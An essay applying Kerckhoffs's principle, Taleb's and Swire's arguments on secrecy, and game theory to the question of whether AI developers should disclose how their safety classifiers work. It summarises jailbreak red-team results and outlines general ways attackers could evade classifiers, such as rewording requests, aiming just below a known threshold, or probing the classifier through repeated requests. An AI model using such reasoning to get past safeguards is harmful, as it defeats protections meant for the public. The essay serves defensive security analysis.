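# Does disclosing a defence weaken it? Kerckhoffs's principle, secrecy and randomised defence, applied to AI safeguards

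## What can be disclosed about a defence, and who reads it

Anyone who defends a cipher, a bank or a computer network must decide how much to disclose about the way the defence works. Disclosure lets outsiders find and report faults, and lets customers and regulators judge how good the protection is, but it also informs attackers. Cryptographers have argued over this trade-off since the nineteenth century, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face it with the safeguards around their models.

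On 3 September 2026 OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what protections it has put around it. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the "Critical" level of its own scale for hacking ability. Given suitable tools, it can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. OpenAI's protections against misuse include software that monitors requests and answers. The system card describes this software in outline and is a public summary of an internal report, which OpenAI's safety advisers and executives relied on when they approved the launch. OpenAI says the report's other details, including information that attackers could use, are "not suitable for public disclosure".

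### Safety classifiers and the people who test them

A safety classifier is a model that checks requests to an AI system, or its answers, and blocks those it classifies as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one design from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The researchers first wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that set out permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then generated many example conversations of both kinds, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them, one for requests and one for answers. The answer classifier updates its score as the answer is generated and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold.

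A strict threshold stops more attacks but also turns away more people with innocent questions. An early version of Anthropic's system, tuned above all for robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on the company's own chat site. A later version, with a different constitution, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

These classifiers exist mainly to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets an AI system to answer most harmful requests in a domain. To find out whether one exists, they run red-team tests, which are authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards. For their test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The team estimates that 183 of them took an active part and spent more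 than 3,000 hours in total. No participant found a universal jailbreak.

Paid testers of this sort are adaptive attackers, who change method according to what they know or learn about the defence. Other attackers copy a prompt and repeat it until it stops working. OpenAI tested Astra against both. In one test, it counted how many prompts Astra refused from a fixed set that automated attackers had written to break earlier GPT models. In another, automated attackers probed the model and adjusted to its answers over several turns. OpenAI counts the model as successful in this second test only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the *n* attempts the attacker is allowed.

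The second measure is far harsher. If a model resists 99 of every 100 attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that it holds out through 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better still. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up paper, assumes that adversaries will develop new attacks against defences that used to work. Disclosure matters mostly because of such adversaries, since someone who can only paste in a borrowed prompt gains little from reading how a classifier works.

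### Levels of disclosure

The table lists disclosures a developer could make about a classifier, from least to most specific, with invented examples.

| What the developer discloses | Example |
|---|---|
| That a defence exists | "A classifier screens requests about biological weapons." |
| How it works in outline | "A cheap classifier checks everything and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger one." |
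| Its rules and thresholds | "Advice on buying restricted chemicals is off limits, and we cut off any answer that scores above 0.8." |
| Its parameters | The file of numbers that makes up the trained classifier, with which anyone can run a copy |
| The draw on a given occasion | "Your request at 14:02 went to classifier B." |

Developers' public statements mostly stay in the first two rows. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the system card, named the layers of the defence: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and later detection and disruption of abuse. The system card also outlines one layer, in which classifiers monitor the model's internal activity for signs that harmful content is coming and, if they find any, hold back the answer while a separate check runs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives about as much detail.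 It explains that a low-compute probe of the model's internal state screens all traffic, and that anything suspicious goes to a more powerful classifier that examines both sides of the conversation.

A developer can disclose a classifier's rules without disclosing its thresholds. Sharma and colleagues printed their constitutions and explained how they chose thresholds. They tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while false alarms stayed under fixed limits. On one public set of conversations, for example, the system's refusal rate could be at most half a percentage point higher than an unguarded model's. They also wrote that they "omit certain details to preserve system security". A reader of the paper therefore knows what kinds of request the classifier should block and roughly how strict it is, but not the score at which it would block a particular answer.

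Disclosing a classifier's parameters is a bigger step, because anyone who holds them can run a private copy and try unlimited attacks on it without the developer seeing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) ranks what a developer might tell outside evaluators about its safeguards, from a list of the protections in place at the "minimal" end, through architecture and performance figures, to direct access to the classifiers at the "comprehensive" end. It assumes the evaluators work under confidentiality agreements, but still warns that a leak at the comprehensive end could help adversaries build better attacks.

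The last row applies only to a defender who picks at random among several defences, and the draw is the defence picked on a given occasion. The draw is specific, but a leaked one is useless to an attacker by the next request, while leaked parameters stay useful until the developer retrains the classifier. In security engineering, a key is a small secret that security depends on and that its owner can easily change if it leaks. A threshold is a poor key because, although it is only a number, moving it also changes how many legitimate requests the system refuses.

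### Test results

Red-team results need separate treatment because they concern how and when a defence fails. A summary score reveals the least. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming on its newest classifiers, with 198,000 attempts and one high-risk vulnerability found.

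Such figures depend heavily on who did the attacking. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got an intermediate version of Anthropic's system to answer every test question in full detail. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The same paper reports how long attacks took to find. The four that got at least half-detailed answers to every question from the older system took an average of 27 hours, by the testers' own count, and the only such attack on its replacement took 100 hours. These times would be useful both to a buyer of the system and to someone deciding whether an attack is worth the trouble.

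A developer can go further and name the type of attack that worked. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. Four entrants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and the company paid out $55,000. Anthropic's post on the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), briefly lists the broad strategies that succeeded. Cunningham and colleagues described two classes of attack on the older classifiers in the same paper that introduced a redesign to counter them. Timing can matter as much as content, since a named weakness is less useful to an attacker once it has been fixed.

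The attack itself, meaning the working text that another person could reuse, can also be disclosed, but developers guard it closely. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for jailbreaks of its biology safeguards into a standing private programme, raised the top reward to $50,000 and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the terms of an earlier round, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, a non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, completions, findings and communications.

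The same choice about how much to disclose arises for outside reviews as a whole. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes four approaches: no public information, a statement that the review took place, a summary report and a detailed report. It also suggests a possible compromise, a contract clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings but requires it to reveal the review's purpose and dates. The public would then know that the review had taken place and could ask why its findings were not published.

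### Who reads a disclosure

Attackers use disclosures to choose a target and then a method. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, points this out for model cards, the public fact sheets that accompany AI models. A card that records a model's safeguards helps well-meaning people find well-protected models, but it also helps offenders find vulnerable ones. Even the first row of the table can help offenders in this way, since they may infer from a blank entry that a model lacks a safeguard.

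A good-faith finder, someone who looks for flaws in order to report them, needs much the same information as an attacker. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), outside experts can use details of a developer's safeguards to identify weaknesses, which helps the developer improve, but details of monitoring systems and classifiers, and of how the developer stress-tests them, could expose vulnerabilities. Sharma and colleagues got the benefit with less exposure by describing the system's architecture to testers they had picked from 800 applicants, partly for demonstrated ethical judgment.

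Rival developers can copy a defence that works, which benefits the public but is less welcome to the firm that paid for the research. Companies therefore have a commercial reason for silence that is easy to mistake for a security reason. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI allows itself to redact or summarise published results and safeguards where necessary, "such as to protect intellectual property or safety". A reader who finds a gap in a report cannot tell which of the two reasons explains it. Companies may also want to avoid embarrassment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that developers may be reluctant to release stress-test results that point to inadequate safeguards.

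Customers mostly want to know how the defence will affect their own work. OpenAI warned them that Astra's extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive security work. Software developers who build on safety filters also want explanations. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) reports that working-group participants observed that it is often unclear why a filter blocks a specific input or output. An exact explanation would help honest and dishonest customers alike to rephrase a blocked request.

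Regulators have to check whether a developer's claims are true, so they can receive material that is never made public. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, which for most evaluations means at least 20 business days. But outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Through such private channels, a developer can choose who receives information as well as how detailed it is. OpenAI, for example, did not publish the biological misuse scenarios it uses to test Astra's safeguards, but shared them with selected third parties for feedback.

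### Rock-paper-scissors

Arguments about disclosure often borrow from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each side's result depends on what the other side does. Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game if the winner of each round gains a point and the loser loses one, because one side's gain always equals the other's loss. A contest between a developer and its attackers is close to zero-sum, but not exactly, because blocking an honest customer hurts the developer without benefiting any attacker.

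In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock will lose every round once the opponent notices. The player can avoid this with a randomised policy, which picks each move by fixed odds. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. If the odds are one third for each move, the opponent will on average win a third of the rounds, tie a third and lose a third, whatever they play. If both players use these odds, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A pair of strategies with that property is called a Nash equilibrium.

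In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before choosing. If a rock-paper-scissors player announces "rock", the opponent plays paper and wins every time. Announcing equal odds for the three moves does no harm, because the opponent has no better reply than before. Uneven odds fall in between. If a player announces rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each, the opponent can play paper every round, winning half and losing a quarter, for an average gain of a quarter of a point per round. Even a player who uses equal odds will lose a round if the opponent learns which move has been picked for it.

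There are three main positions on what a defender should do. The first follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable key. On this view, defenders should assume attackers know the defence and build it to survive that. Others, including the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb, hold that defenders should keep their defences secret because attackers adapt to whatever they learn. A third proposal is to publish a randomised policy and keep only the result of each draw secret. For example, a guard might announce the odds of checking each door but not which door comes next.

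## The case for assuming the attacker knows the defence

### A cipher in enemy hands

The rule that a defence should survive the enemy's knowledge of it began as military advice. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out what officers should demand of a cipher. He thought little of the ciphers then in use. During the Russo-Turkish war, he writes, a coded dispatch reached the French war ministry while the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try reading it without the key, and the officer succeeded within a few hours.

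Enemies also stole ciphers. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard got hold of the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help Spanish forces retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

Kerckhoffs accepted that many ingenious schemes would do for a few people exchanging letters for a short time, but he set six stricter conditions for a cipher that all of an army's commanders would use indefinitely. It should be unbreakable in practice, work over the telegraph, be portable and be easy to use. The other two conditions concern secrecy. The system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble, a condition cryptographers now call Kerckhoffs's principle. Its users must also be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

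Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of the tables, dictionaries and machines that made a cipher work. The French army then relied on a code dictionary, a book that replaces words and phrases with numbers or groups of letters. Kerckhoffs pointed out that the enemy could obtain the book even if junior staff were loyal. If many people carried copies, the enemy might capture one in any engagement that one of them took part in.

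Kerckhoffs applied the rule even to a cipher he thought strong. The Austrian colonel Fleissner had improved the grille, a metal plate with windows through which the sender writes a few letters, then turns the plate and writes more. Kerckhoffs wrote that the improvements seemed to have made it indecipherable, but he still rejected it for use in war because it absolutely required secrecy.

Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries saw less need for a strong cipher, arguing that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours and that an army can always change its key. He replied that some messages matter for much longer, such as those from a besieged commander to the army coming to relieve him. An enemy who solves one message can also read every other message in the same key. Kerckhoffs thought it essential that users be able to change the key, but a mistake to rely on them doing so during the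 upheavals of a long campaign. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the preface to their reissue of an English translation, Gantmann and Akhawe write that people who cite Kerckhoffs often forget his requirement that the key be replaceable.

### From ciphers to computers

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, turned the rule into a mathematical assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a cipher as a family of transformations, one for each possible key, together with the probability that the sender picks each key. He then assumed that the enemy knows the family and the probabilities, but not which key the sender picked. If there is only one possible key, there is no secrecy, because the enemy knows everything the intended reader knows.

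Shannon anticipated the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which cipher they face. He answered that one can treat this uncertainty as part of the key. A codebreaker who is unsure which of three types of cipher produced a message can assign each type a probability and work on all three. Hiding the design therefore adds little protection. It at most triples the number of possibilities to consider, whereas adding one random letter to the key of a Vigenère cipher, which uses a keyword to shift the letters of a message, multiplies that number by 26.

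His other answer was that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, since designers must expect the enemy to find out their system eventually. He compared it to the game-theory assumption that the opponent finds out one's strategy, as the second mover does in a Stackelberg game.

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the rule to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of their eight design principles, "open design", holds that a protection mechanism should depend on attackers lacking specific keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how it works (page reprinted in Levchenko's 2017 course handout, *Principles*). Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without endangering anyone's data, and sceptical users can check that it is good enough for their purpose.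 Saltzer and Schroeder added that it is not realistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

By the 1990s the idea had become a slogan, "no security through obscurity". In *Security Through Obscurity*, a post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, a co-author of the 1991 handbook *Practical Unix Security* accepts some of the blame for spreading the slogan.

### What is wrong with relying on secrecy

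When a defence depends on a secret design, one leak exposes everyone who uses it, and the maker has to devise a new product and get it to every user. Kerckhoffs made this kind of objection to the code dictionary. A leaked password, by contrast, affects only one customer, who can change it. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know the secret, so the argument is strongest for things that are sold or issued widely and weaker for a system that a few employees run in one building.

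Secrecy can also hide flaws from the people who would fix them. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, argued that hiding weaknesses makes repair less likely and exploitation more likely. Their text was a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and it expired without becoming an official document. They point out that hackers gain status by sharing security holes, so knowledge of a hole tends to spread among attackers whether or not professionals discuss it. Their main example is a weakness in the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. They say that attackers knew of it long before most defenders did. In their judgement the silence probably delayed cryptographic protection for the system, though this is only one case. They also favour giving the manufacturer a short early warning,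 so that it can write and test a repair before publication.

Sellers who can hide flaws have less reason to look for them. In *Security by Obscurity* (2003), Mercuri and Neumann warned customers against the "false hopes" of relying on secrecy. One of their examples is Clipper, a US government encryption standard designed so that police could monitor communications. The cipher was classified, but in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users escape the monitoring.

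A dispute over telephone networks raised the same problem. In the United States, telephone companies had to report large service disruptions to the Federal Communications Commission, which wanted to extend the rule to high-speed data lines and wireless networks. In June 2004 the Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep the reports secret, fearing that they would help terrorists identify critical targets. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security, replied in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* (2004) that secrecy usually contributes only to a false sense of security. He thought that everyone is safer when customers have the information they need to press companies for improvements.

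An outage report records failures, so it is closer to a red-team result than to a description of how a classifier works. People can complain that a telephone exchange keeps breaking down without knowing how it is built. The argument about neglect is therefore mainly a case for publishing how well a defence performs. A designer can meet the argument about brittleness without publishing anything, by making sure that a leak would do little harm.

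### Assuming disclosure and publishing

People who cite Kerckhoffs often confuse the claim that designers should build a defence as if the enemy knew how it worked with the claim that they should publish it. *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, an encyclopedia entry by Petitcolas, defines the principle as requiring that security lie only in the choice of keys, and that everything else "should be considered public knowledge". A designer can meet that requirement and still keep the cipher's design secret. Shannon's theory first appeared in a confidential report in 1945 and became public only after the authorities had declassified it.

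Someone can consistently accept the first claim and reject the second. A footnote in Saltzer and Schroeder describes people who did so, many of them used to military security. They generally agreed that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance, but some still wanted to keep its design secret, because secrecy could make breaking in much harder and, above all, more likely to be detected. An attacker who has to learn the design by trial and error makes mistakes that a defender may notice.

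Publishing does not guarantee a sound design either. A company can publish a weak system that no competent person ever examines. Mercuri and Neumann noted that open source, or releasing a program's code for anyone to inspect, does not by itself make a system secure, and that the system must also be examined and tested for the setting in which people will use it.

The case for publishing therefore also assumes that outsiders will find and report faults the designers missed, and that this benefit will outweigh what attackers learn. Whether this holds depends on who examines the published defence. Kerckhoffs favoured openness for a different reason. He thought officers would stop making the blunders that give away a key only after studying codebreaking themselves, and they could not study methods that the ministry kept secret.

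| | Design as if the enemy knows the system? | Publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kerckhoffs | Yes | Yes. Military schools should teach the method openly, and foreign armies may copy it. |
| Shannon | Yes, as an assumption for calculating secrecy | He does not discuss it. |
| Saltzer and Schroeder | Yes | Yes, while recording that others disagree. |
| Bellovin and Bush | Yes, quoting Kerckhoffs | They want open discussion of flaws, after a short warning to the manufacturer. |
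| Mercuri and Neumann | They reject reliance on secrecy. | Sellers should disclose critical components to those who can show a need to know. |
| Schneier | He considers secrecy mostly a false comfort. | He wants companies to report flaws and failures. |

Writers on the subject broadly agree that a defence should be designed on the assumption that the attacker knows it, but they differ widely on whether to disclose it. A company that cites Kerckhoffs to justify keeping its design secret while testing it against attackers who know it is applying his second requirement correctly, although he himself wanted more openness.

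### Security by transparency

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this history to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. Companies have generally preferred to hide how they collect data and train their models, and sceptics of transparency argue that too much of it would harm public safety, the security of the systems and business interests. Hall, Mundahl and Park concede that if a developer builds in the best available protections, also concealing how the system works may make it harder to break, because attackers first have to figure it out. But they object to hiding as the main protection, because it creates a false sense of security. They also hold that, over decades, opacity has tended to weaken designs indirectly.

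Hall and colleagues call the alternative "security by transparency", and one lesson they draw from it for AI is that developers should say what their safeguards do not cover. Security engineers write a threat model, a statement of which attacks a system should withstand and under what conditions. Hall and colleagues think AI research has been better at describing what a system guarantees than what it does not. Ideally, anyone who thinks of a new threat could look up whether the safeguards are meant to stop it. The developer of a safety classifier, for example, might state that it screens for help with biological weapons but not for help with fraud. This gives attackers some guidance, but it also stops customers from relying on protection that does not exist.

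Developers should also let outsiders look for faults. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage such testing, and some researchers have had to redact parts of their findings. Hall and colleagues compare the situation with the early years of computer security, when companies often responded to reports of flaws with legal threats. Security researchers now mostly favour staged disclosure, in which the finder tells the company privately and publishes after allowing time for repairs.

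Hall and colleagues describe security by transparency as a way of reasoning about what to disclose, to whom, and what to keep secret, so it does not require a company to publish everything. They describe how the US standards agency NIST chooses ciphers through competitions in several rounds, with a full public description required for every candidate. Companies then use these publicly scrutinised ciphers inside products whose wider design they keep secret.

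Their evidence is mostly the experience of the security field, which they illustrate with attempts to anonymise personal data. Organisations including AOL and Netflix released records that they thought nobody could trace to individuals. Experts had already doubted the techniques, but organisations took the risk seriously only after researchers re-identified people in published data. This supports the view that demonstrated attacks change behaviour more than warnings do. It is less informative about safety classifiers, because the paper covers AI transparency generally and does not measure what attackers gain from reading about a particular safeguard.

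Hall and colleagues also identify places where the comparison with security is weaker. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be private, whereas the data that passes through an ordinary secure system is mostly separate from its design. Publishing the measure that decides an outcome can also make it less useful, because people then aim at the measure. For example, someone who knows the exact score at which a classifier blocks an answer can try to stay just below it. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful simply because people know its full details.

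### What would a classifier's key be?

The key is where the analogy between ciphers and AI safeguards is weakest. A cipher protects a message because the intended reader has a key that the enemy lacks. Honest and dishonest customers of an AI system use the same interface, and the honest ones have no secret that distinguishes them. In Shannon's terms, a classifier with fixed parameters is a cipher with only one key. An attacker who obtains the parameters can compute exactly how the classifier will respond to any request.

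It is also harder to say when someone has broken a classifier than a cipher. Shannon could define perfect secrecy exactly, as the condition that intercepting a coded message does not change the probabilities the enemy should assign to its possible meanings. No comparable definition exists for a classifier, because whether an answer is harmful, and how harmful, is a matter of judgement. Cunningham and colleagues' results, for example, depend on whether a successful attack must get fully detailed answers to every test question or only half-detailed ones. A classifier also refuses some honest requests, so its strength against attackers has to be judged alongside the number it refuses.

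A company that keeps its classifier on its own servers also has an advantage over an army, which had to send its code books into the field, where the enemy could capture them. Saltzer and Schroeder's remark about widely distributed systems therefore applies only weakly to such a company, but it applies in full when a developer releases a model and its safeguards for anyone to download, because every attacker then has a copy. The company's advantage is limited because customers can send the classifier requests of their own choosing and see which ones it blocks, whereas Kerckhoffs's codebreakers had to work with whatever messages they could intercept.

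A good key for a classifier would be easy to change without affecting honest users. It would have many possible values, and an attack developed against one value would fail against the next. A threshold is a poor key because moving it affects honest users and only a narrow range of values is usable. The list of rules is also a poor key because it determines what the system is for. A developer that changed the definition of a forbidden subject every month to confuse attackers would also confuse its customers.

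The trained parameters come closer to being a key. They have many possible values, and a developer can replace them by training a new classifier on the same rules. But retraining takes much more work than changing a password, and two classifiers trained on similar examples may make similar mistakes, so a trick that fools the old classifier may also fool the new one.

Having many possible keys is also no protection if each use reveals something about the key. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys. Yet Shannon noted that about 50 letters of coded English are usually enough to leave only one plausible solution. An attacker similarly learns something about a classifier's parameters from every request it blocks or allows. A developer that relied on keeping the parameters secret would have to limit how often each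 person can probe the system, or replace the classifier regularly. Kerckhoffs's warning against counting on changes of key in a long campaign also applies to replacing the classifier.

An account credential behaves like a key. A developer can reserve sensitive kinds of help for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, and can cancel a leaked password without changing the classifier. This fits Saltzer and Schroeder's idea of a publicly known mechanism protected by secrets that are easy to replace. However, a credential only controls who gets past the classifier, and doesn't help the classifier assess requests from customers the developer hasn't checked. Choosing at random among several classifiers for each request might also serve as a key, if the classifiers fail on different attacks.

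### Testing against an informed attacker

Even if a classifier has no satisfactory key, a developer can still test it as if attackers knew how it worked. Testers would get everything except what the developer has named as the key, or everything if it has named none. The developer need not publish any of this, because the confidential access for outside evaluators that Charnock and colleagues describe would be enough.

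Testing with informed attackers is necessary because a result from uninformed attackers reflects both the classifier's strength and the attackers' ignorance, which could end overnight. Suppose that testers who know nothing about a classifier need 100 hours to break it, and equally skilled testers with full knowledge need 20. Secrecy then adds 80 hours to an attack for as long as the secret holds. A developer that ran only the first test would attribute all 100 hours to the classifier, and would not know how much protection would remain after a leak.

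Overestimating the attacker, however, does more harm with AI safeguards than in cryptography. Guarding against an overestimated codebreaker usually takes only a longer key, which is little burden to anyone. A developer who overestimates the attackers of an AI system may set the classifier so strictly that it refuses many honest users, as the early version of Anthropic's system did. The developer can reasonably choose the threshold based on the attackers it expects, as long as it also knows how the classifier performs against an informed one.

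## The case for keeping defences secret

### Taleb on September 11

Kerckhoffs and Shannon held that a good defence must work even when the enemy knows about it. Nassim Nicholas Taleb was more interested in how the enemy uses that knowledge. In the *Prologue to The Black Swan* (2007), he wrote that if people had found the risk of the 11 September 2001 attacks reasonably conceivable the day before, fighter planes would have circled above the twin towers, airliners would have had locked bulletproof doors, and the attack would not have happened. Something else might have happened instead, though he did not know what. He concluded that whatever a defender learns, for example that New York is an easy target, "may become inconsequential if your enemy knows that you know it".

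The hijackers' plan worked because nobody had prepared for it. If the authorities had known about it, they would have locked the cockpit doors. Hijackers who learned of the locked doors would have dropped the plan and looked for one the authorities had not thought of, leaving the authorities guarding against an attack that nobody intended to make.

Knowledge keeps its value better when there is no enemy to adapt to it. Taleb also mentions the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which would have done less damage if people had expected it, because fewer would have lived on the exposed coasts and there would have been a warning system.

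Taleb's argument supports hiding defences only if attackers can adapt to what they learn more easily than defenders can adapt in turn, and he does not recommend secrecy himself. His own remedy is closer to Kerckhoffs's principle. In a footnote to a later edition of the prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, he advises concentrating on robustness to errors rather than on better predictions. A robust defence limits the harm from attacks that nobody foresaw, so it should lose little of its effectiveness when attackers find out about it.

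### Getting round, moving on and giving up

When people say a defence stops working once attackers know about it, they may mean several things, not all of them bad for the defender.

The attacker may get round the defence and reach the same target another way. Taleb's example is the Maginot Line, the wall France built after the First World War along the route by which Germany had invaded. Hitler went around it almost effortlessly. Schneier on Security's *Taleb on the Limitations of Risk Management* quotes an interview in which Taleb warns that people who examine some scenarios at the expense of others can end up worse off. An attacker might get round a safety classifier by rewording a harmful request so that it no longer matches the published rules. The defender then suffers the harm despite spending resources on protection, although the detour may delay the attacker.

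An attacker who learns of a defence may move to another target, as a burglar who sees an alarm on one house may break into the next. The alarm protects its owner but does little to reduce burglary on the street. Similarly, if a would-be poisoner reads about one company's classifier and turns to a rival's less protected model, the first company has fewer attackers to deal with, but the public may be in as much danger as before.

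The attacker may also give up, in which case the defence has worked completely but there is no visible sign of it. Taleb imagines a legislator who gets a law passed requiring airlines to have locked bulletproof cockpit doors from 10 September 2001. The law prevents the attack, so nobody learns that it was needed. Pilots complain about the doors, and voters who see only the expense may vote the legislator out. The defender's only real worry in this case is that someone will remove the defence because it appears useless. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it judged a classifier by the number of attacks it blocked, because the records do not include people who never tried.

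A made-up example shows how the three outcomes affect the value of secrecy. Suppose an attacker can strike a railway station or a market. A successful attack would do 100 units of damage at the station and 60 at the market, and either attack has a 50% chance of success. The attacker chooses the station, where the expected damage is 50, over the market, where it is 30. The government then installs a defence that cuts the chance of success at the station to 10%, and so the expected damage there to 10. Suppose also that the attacker will not attempt any attack whose expected damage is below 20.

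| | Attacker does not know of the defence | Attacker knows of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| The market is also open to attack | Strikes the station: 10 | Strikes the market: 30 |
| The station is the only target | Strikes the station: 10 | Gives up: 0 |

Every figure in the table is better than the 50 units the government would expect without the defence, so the defence is still worth having when attackers know about it. Keeping it secret saves 20 units if the attacker can go elsewhere, but loses 10 if an attacker who knew about it would have given up. A private owner responsible only for the station would always rather advertise the defence. Game theorists have built formal models of this kind of choice. *Gaming Security by Obscurity*, for example, treats security as a contest in which each side gathers information about what sort of opponent it faces.

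In this example, disclosure can hurt the government even if nobody gets round the station's defence. Secrecy helps only while the attacker doesn't know about the defence, and an attacker who fails at the station may work out why and try the market next time.

### Secrecy as one layer

Few people who favour secrecy want to depend on it alone. The CERIAS post that took some blame for the slogan "no security through obscurity" also defends obscurity. It argues that hiding how a system works provides some protection because it increases the work an attacker has to do, which is one goal of security. But the post warns that attackers may discover the secret, tell nobody, and exploit it for some time before the owner realises there is anything to fix.

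How much the extra work matters depends on what a successful attack is worth to the attacker. In the earlier imaginary example, informed testers break the classifier in 20 hours and uninformed ones in 100. If an attacker's time costs $50 an hour, secrecy raises the cost of an attack from $1,000 to $5,000. This deters someone who would pay up to $3,000, but has no effect on someone who would pay only $500 and so would not have attacked anyway. Someone who would pay $10,000 still attacks, but takes 80 hours longer. That delay is useful if the developer uses it to look for the attacker or change the secret.

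Secrecy works best against people who attack many targets at once and do not care which of them fall. One website owner described how, in 2015, a flaw in an add-on for WordPress, a program for running websites, let attackers get into site databases. Attackers searched the web for vulnerable sites and wrecked some of them. The owner's site had the flaw too but was not damaged, apparently because the owner had renamed the database tables and the standard attack looked for the default names. The owner installed a corrected version a few days later. Someone targeting that particular site could have tried other names.

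Cheap automated labour may reduce this advantage. The same site owner gave a hard hacking exercise to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, which solved it in four and a half hours for about $300. That price would discourage someone who attacks thousands of sites at random, but few people who want to break into a single valuable target. Stronger models have since overtaken Opus 4.5 and may do such work for less.

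### Swire's model

Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, tried to explain why experts disagree about secrecy. Soldiers learn that "loose lips sink ships", while cryptographers learn that "there is no security through obscurity". Swire thought each group might be right about its own circumstances.

Peter Swire's 2004 paper classifies disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. This gives four typical cases, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*.

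| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the location of an army's traps | Information sharing: a warning passed between the FBI and the CIA |
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: facts that are already widely known | Open source: program code that many outsiders check and use |

An army can identify its own people and order them to improve a defence, so it gains little from public disclosure. The maker of a widely used program may have no way to reach only friendly users and no authority to make them install a repair, in which case publishing does more good. A classifier on a developer's own servers is closer to the military case, because the developer can repair it for every customer at once without asking them. Disclosure might still help outsiders find faults that the developer's staff had missed.

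How much a disclosure helps attackers depends on what they would have found out anyway. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft of the argument, used the example of a pit in a garden path, covered with leaves and with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The first trespasser at night is likely to fall in. But one who jumps clear will walk around the pit on the way out, and one who survives the fall can radio its location to friends. After that, the leaves no longer hide the pit from the trespassers.

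In the draft and the later paper, the value of hiding a defence depends on five things. The trick has to work well against someone who does not know about it. Secrecy is worth less if there are many attacks, if attackers learn something from each, and if they tell one another. It is worth more if the defender can change the defence between attacks. For example, a defender who unpredictably fills in old pits and digs new ones makes even a perfect map of last week's pits useless. Swire combined these factors into one he called uniqueness, which is high when the attacker is in much the same position as the first person ever to try.

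Swire illustrated low uniqueness with a program that a hacker could break in twelve ways, eleven of which lead to a trap that freezes the program permanently. A hacker with one copy has an 11 in 12 chance of losing it. A hacker who can get more copies can try each way in turn, and finds the safe one after 6.5 tries on average and 12 at most. Attacks of this kind take few resources and can come from anywhere. Swire reported that American military computers were attacked more than 10,000 times a month.

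He made an exception for surveillance. A trespasser who falls into a pit has found it, but one who walks past a hidden camera may never know it was there. The camera can therefore stay secret through many attacks, as long as the owner does not publish the pictures.

Among an AI developer's defences, a classifier that blocks an answer is like the pit, because the user immediately sees that something has happened. A system that quietly flags an account for staff to review later is like the camera. By Swire's reasoning, the developer has a better chance of keeping the details of its account monitoring secret than the behaviour of its classifiers. But the monitoring stops being secret if the developer always bans people immediately after the request that gave them away.

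#### Objections to the model

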